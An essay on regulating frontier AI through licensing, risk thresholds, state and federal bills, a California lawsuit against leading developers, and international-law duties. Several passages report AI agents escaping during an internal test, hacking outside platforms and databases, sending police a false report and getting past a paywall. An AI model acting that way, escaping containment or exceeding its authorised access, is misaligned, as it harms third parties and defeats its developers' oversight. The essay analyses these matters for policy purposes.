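Critics often say drug regulators are too slow, because the public blames them for dangerous drugs they approve but seldom for patients who die waiting. AI licensing would have the same fault. About 62 million people die each year. If a new system would prevent a tenth of those deaths and a licence delays it by six months, 3.1 million people die who would have lived. To save as many in expectation, the review must cut the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. The strength of this objection therefore depends mostly on how likely extinction is. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, the required cut is small. Someone who puts it at one in 10,000 should oppose the review, because even removing the whole risk would save only 800,000 lives in expectation.

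### Limits for reactors and aircraft

Other dangerous industries have numerical limits on risk. The table compares some of these limits with a 1% annual risk of extinction, which is roughly Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, spread evenly across the years.

| Official limit or goal | Highest chance | A 1% annual risk is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| US goal for the death of someone living near a nuclear plant in a reactor accident | About 1 in 2 million a year | 20,000 |
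| British limit for the death of a member of the public from an industrial hazard | 1 in 10,000 a year | 100 |
| US benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 a year | 100 |
| Failure of an airliner's systems that would cause a crash | 1 in a billion per flight hour, for each type of failure | 1,100 (per hour) |

Core damage need not kill anyone. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no known deaths.

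The comparison with aircraft depends on whether risk is measured per hour or per year. The limit of one in a billion per hour applies to each way the systems could fail, and regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred such ways, so the total allowance is one in ten million per hour. A 1% extinction risk spread over every hour of the year is only about 11 times that. But passengers spend few hours in the air. Someone who flies for 50 hours a year would face a five-in-a-million chance of dying from such a failure, which is 1/2,000 of the risk from AI, and could avoid it by not flying.

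These limits concern single people, plants or aircraft. Some regulators are stricter about accidents that could kill many people at once. Under a Dutch guideline for chemical plants, an accident killing ten or more people should happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one killing a hundred or more at most once in 10 million. The permitted frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths. For eight billion deaths, this formula gives a limit of about one chance in 60 billion trillion a year. No engineer could show that anything meets that limit, so the guideline is useless for AI. But it shows that some regulators give large accidents much more weight than their expected deaths alone would.

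The comparison is unfair to developers in one way, because Hubinger estimated the danger from AI as a whole, while the limits apply to one plant or aircraft. If five developers contributed equally, each would add 0.2% a year, still 4,000 times the American goal for people living near a reactor.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence the way engineers calculate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps and valves. A developer told to show a risk below one in two million could produce the figure without learning anything about the actual risk. Until someone finds a method, a regulator could ask for evidence that it can check. The developer might show that a model lacks some dangerous ability, or that outside experts tried and failed to break its containment. It would also have to say in advance which test results would make it stop.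 This is weaker than a numerical limit, but a developer that couldn't provide the evidence would still get no licence. A developer whose own leaders think its next system has a 10% chance of killing everyone would fail any limit in the table, so licensing would amount to a ban for that developer until it found a safer method.

### What the law already requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.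 California's developers don't need the state's permission to train or release a model, so each still chooses how much risk to accept, but it must explain that choice publicly.

The European Union's AI Act grants stronger powers. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models normally apply to those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which covers loss of control. But under the code, each company proposes and justifies its own threshold for acceptable risk, which the Commission can challenge.

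The US federal government has been approving models without a licensing law. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce used export-control powers to require a licence for distributing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo to the Commerce Secretary, called this a significant new use of those powers. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the launch of its next models to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress writes that the administration formalised the practice of government approval when it cleared GPT-5.6 for broad launch in July.

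This kind of approval has the main advantage of a licence, because the developer no longer decides alone. But the public can't see how much danger officials accept, and a developer can't tell what it has to prove. In August, five Democratic senators pressed the administration about its unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). The executive order on pre-release reviews describes them as voluntary.

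### Who could stop a model under the federal proposals

Members of Congress have made three main proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated a fourth plan. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises Politico's report on the leaked text.

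| Proposal | Who evaluates models | What could stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | Government power to block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Failure to meet government standards, a decision by the Commerce Secretary that release is unacceptably dangerous, or an emergency order | Stronger ones survive |
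| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the companies may pay | A federal judge's order, at the department's request | Some give way to the federal law |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since July, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Democratic support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July bill as setting duties that varied with the developer's size and replacing differing state rules with a single national standard. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, and a developer that finds a more efficient training method could build a more capable model below the threshold. The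 revised bill is Lori Trahan's, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill comes closest to the licence described above, because a developer would need approval before releasing a model, whether or not anyone had shown that the model was dangerous. But requiring approval only for release may be too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a system could also escape its developer's control before release.

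Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require people to stay in charge of research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties and that an emergency power would cover models posing a serious and immediate danger.

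Most of the draft's measures would not apply for 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that AI might be fully able to improve itself in 2027. If that happens, the rules on self-improvement would take effect only afterwards.

#### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. California uses the same two figures, but to define the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for and report.

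The figures are strict. With eight billion people alive, even a one in 160 million risk of extinction amounts to 50 expected deaths. But the word "imminent" could let a dangerous model through. A developer could accept that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade and still deny that the model it released this month is about to do so. Someone would have to argue that the danger was imminent for each model separately, perhaps before the model had caused any harm.

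Under the bill, an evaluator who finds an imminent risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department can then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a suspension would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode points out that the bill doesn't also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The government therefore has the burden of proof, and if it can't meet it, the model stays in use.

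Critics also object that the evaluators could certify themselves, and that the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and many of those ratings proved far too generous. Anthropic's draft would only bar payment that depends on an evaluation's results, so a company could still choose a friendlier evaluator the next year.

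Anthropic's preference for judges reflects a reasonable worry that a government able to stop any model can use that power to punish a company it dislikes or to demand favours. The June licence requirement shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and executives. But a law can guard against misuse of this power without resolving every doubt in developers' favour. It could let an order take effect at once, make it expire unless a judge confirmed it within two weeks, and require the judge to weigh the danger to the public as well as the developer's losses.

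Hashim says the draft has good rules on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has conceded that the part overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. A spokesperson defended the draft as sensible policies that the company had advocated since June.

#### Regulators who depend on the industry

Any expert regulator of AI will need information and probably staff from the companies it oversees, and may come to see the risk as they do. In September a coalition of campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders about this danger, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups want binding standards set by the government and compulsory, independent audits. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to this. Government evaluators don't depend on a developer for fees, although some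 might hope to work for it later. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers.

A regulator can also lose its independence from the rest of the government. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. The Commerce Department's main purpose is to help American business, and the president can fire its Secretary. The Secretary could stop a private company, but would be a poor check on an AI project run by the president. None of these bills would make the decision accountable to the 96% of people who live outside the United States.

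### The California lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business asked a San Francisco court to take action that Congress had not taken. The groups are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Irreplaceable Education Fund and Heat Initiative. The first two had signed the September letter to Senate leaders.

Their claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Despite its name, the law isn't limited to competition between companies. A practice counts as unlawful if it breaks another law, so plaintiffs can use the statute to enforce that law too. A court can't award damages under the statute, but it can order the defendant to stop, which suits a complaint about extinction because damages would be useless.

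Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. The plaintiffs object to letting AI systems improve themselves and to any attempt to build AGI or superintelligence. They also object to deploying a system if it could cause a catastrophe, if it breaks into outsiders' computers, or if its developer could lose control of it.

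The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a wrong that covers harm to the health or comfort of a whole community. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems. The order would also stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into such systems.

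#### Using the companies' own words

Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs rely heavily on statements by the companies' leaders. They quote Amodei's 25% figure, Musk's warning of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime there would be great companies.

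Courts usually exclude statements made outside court, but plaintiffs can use a defendant's own statements against it. The executives' statements show that the companies knew of the danger, and make it difficult for them to dismiss the case as science fiction. They are much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Amodei's figure may include disasters that most people survive, and Altman was speaking before OpenAI existed. The executives can also say that they were warning about the technology in general.

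The incidents are stronger evidence because they have already happened. The complaint describes hundreds of OpenAI agents escaping in July and hacking an outside platform, and an attempted attack on the University of New Mexico's digital library. Other AI agents got into an Australian government health database, sent Philadelphia police a false report, and got past a paywall protecting Georgia's vote counts. A judge could find these acts unlawful without deciding anything about extinction.

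#### The obstacles

Since 2004, a private plaintiff has been able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if the practice it is challenging cost it money or property. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it had to divert staff time to counter the practice, so groups that campaign on AI may be able to sue. This is an odd basis for a case about human survival, because the right to sue would depend on the group's expenses rather than on the risk of death.

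Judges are also reluctant to issue orders based on fears about the future. The plaintiffs can point to past break-ins, but these did only modest harm, and the plaintiffs want a sweeping order. The companies will probably say that if agents escape during tests, the remedy is to require safer testing. If the plaintiffs win anything, it seems most likely to be an order of this kind. Requiring developers to contain agents properly would be useful, but they could still build superintelligence in a more secure laboratory.

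California courts can decline an unfair-competition claim that would make them decide complicated policy questions better suited to lawmakers or an agency. The companies can argue that this is such a claim, and that the legislature has already chosen publication and reporting over prohibition. The plaintiffs can answer that a law requiring companies to report dangers doesn't permit them to create those dangers. The judge would also have to define "more capable" so that the companies know what an order forbids. Some California courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness, and a judge who used that test would have to weigh the chance of extinction against cures for disease.

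Even if the plaintiffs won completely, the court order would bind only five groups of companies and none of the Chinese developers. If those developers are less careful, the order could leave the world in more danger, for the reasons described in the racing models. The plaintiffs could reply that restricting the leading companies would also slow everyone who learns from them.

A judge's lack of a worldwide mandate is less of a problem when forbidding the risk than when permitting it, because only permitting it requires consent from people abroad.

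Bot Mutiny found that, as of 13 November, no defendant in the case had filed a response and no court had ruled.

#### Lawsuits by states

State governments may have a better chance, because they can sue on behalf of the public without having lost money themselves. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users. In September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though its statement doesn't establish that the lawsuit caused the pause.

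Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. They want a court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Such an order would be close to a licence, because OpenAI would have to prove alignment before going ahead. It is narrower than what the California plaintiffs want, and a judge may find it easier to grant. But a court is badly equipped to decide repeatedly whether a company has proved that a system is aligned, and it would end up needing something like an expert agency.

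### What governments owe people in other countries

A farmer in Kenya can't vote for the members of Congress who are writing these bills and has no practical way to join the case in San Francisco. But international law gives her government some claims against the countries where AI companies operate.

The oldest relevant international duty comes from a case about a smelter in British Columbia whose fumes damaged farms across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no country may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. The International Court of Justice has since recognised a general duty to prevent significant harm to the environment of other countries. This is a duty of due diligence, so a government must do what a careful government would do to prevent the harm, including controlling private companies. It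 doesn't break the duty merely because harm occurs.

In 2001 the United Nations' International Law Commission drew up articles on preventing cross-border harm from dangerous activities. They cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm as well as those with a high probability of lesser harm. A government must authorise such an activity before it starts, have the risk assessed, and notify and consult countries that may be affected. These duties would come much closer to giving outsiders a say than any of the bills before Congress. However, countries have not turned the articles into a treaty, and the articles apply only to harm caused through an activity's physical consequences. That plainly includes poison leaking from a factory. It might also include software that spreads through networks and then takes over laboratories or weapons, but a government that wanted to avoid the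 duties would argue that it doesn't.

Human-rights law gives a second basis. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life, and the committee that oversees it says governments must guard against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the same idea under its own treaty. In 1991 experts warned Turkish authorities that methane could explode at a rubbish tip next to an Istanbul slum. The authorities took no effective action, and an explosion in 1993 killed 39 people. The court held in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life. Governments that ignored AI companies' warnings would seem to be in a similar position if the harm occurred.

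But the Turkish victims lived in Turkey. The covenant's committee believes a government also has duties to people abroad if activities under its control threaten their lives in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The United States has long denied that the covenant applies outside US territory, and China has signed but never ratified it.

#### The precautionary argument

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the right to life and the precautionary principle together oblige governments to regulate AI now. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against a threat of serious and irreversible harm. Experts disagree on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but mostly agree that the chance isn't zero. The professors argue that precaution has become a general principle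 of international law and applies to existential risks from any technology. They say that existing rules don't meet this obligation. Even the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on AI, doesn't specifically address the danger of extinction.

The middle step of Druzin and colleagues' argument is open to dispute, though their conclusion is attractive. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. Most of its history is in environmental law, and the best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, covers only cost-effective measures. The principle also gives little help when both choices threaten lives. If AI could cure fatal diseases, holding it back would cause irreversible harm too, and a government could claim to be acting with precaution in either case. The principle works best for measures that reduce the danger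 without giving up much of the benefit, such as outside testing before a company uses a new model.

Developers' own statements may make the precautionary principle less necessary. A government needs a special rule about uncertainty when the evidence for a danger is thin. If the people building a system put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, the threat is foreseeable in the ordinary sense, and the duties of due diligence already apply. The precautionary principle matters most for governments that reject those estimates and say that nobody knows how large the risk is.

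#### Enforcing the duty against a powerful state

No international court can force the leading AI powers to comply. The International Court of Justice hears a case between countries only if both have accepted its authority, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. Other governments could instead ask the United Nations General Assembly to request an advisory opinion. Vanuatu led a campaign for one on climate change. In 2025 the court advised that countries have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a government can be at fault for failing to regulate private companies. Such an opinion isn't binding, but courts and negotiators can rely on it. An opinion on AI could clarify whether a government must assess the risk to people abroad and consult their governments before licensing a dangerous system.

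A government that builds an AI system itself owes the same duties, but is even less likely to enforce them against itself. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the air over the Pacific. The court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on them while it considered the case. France, which had refused to take part, carried on testing that summer and the next. It then announced that it would move its tests underground, and the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the earlier tests had been lawful.
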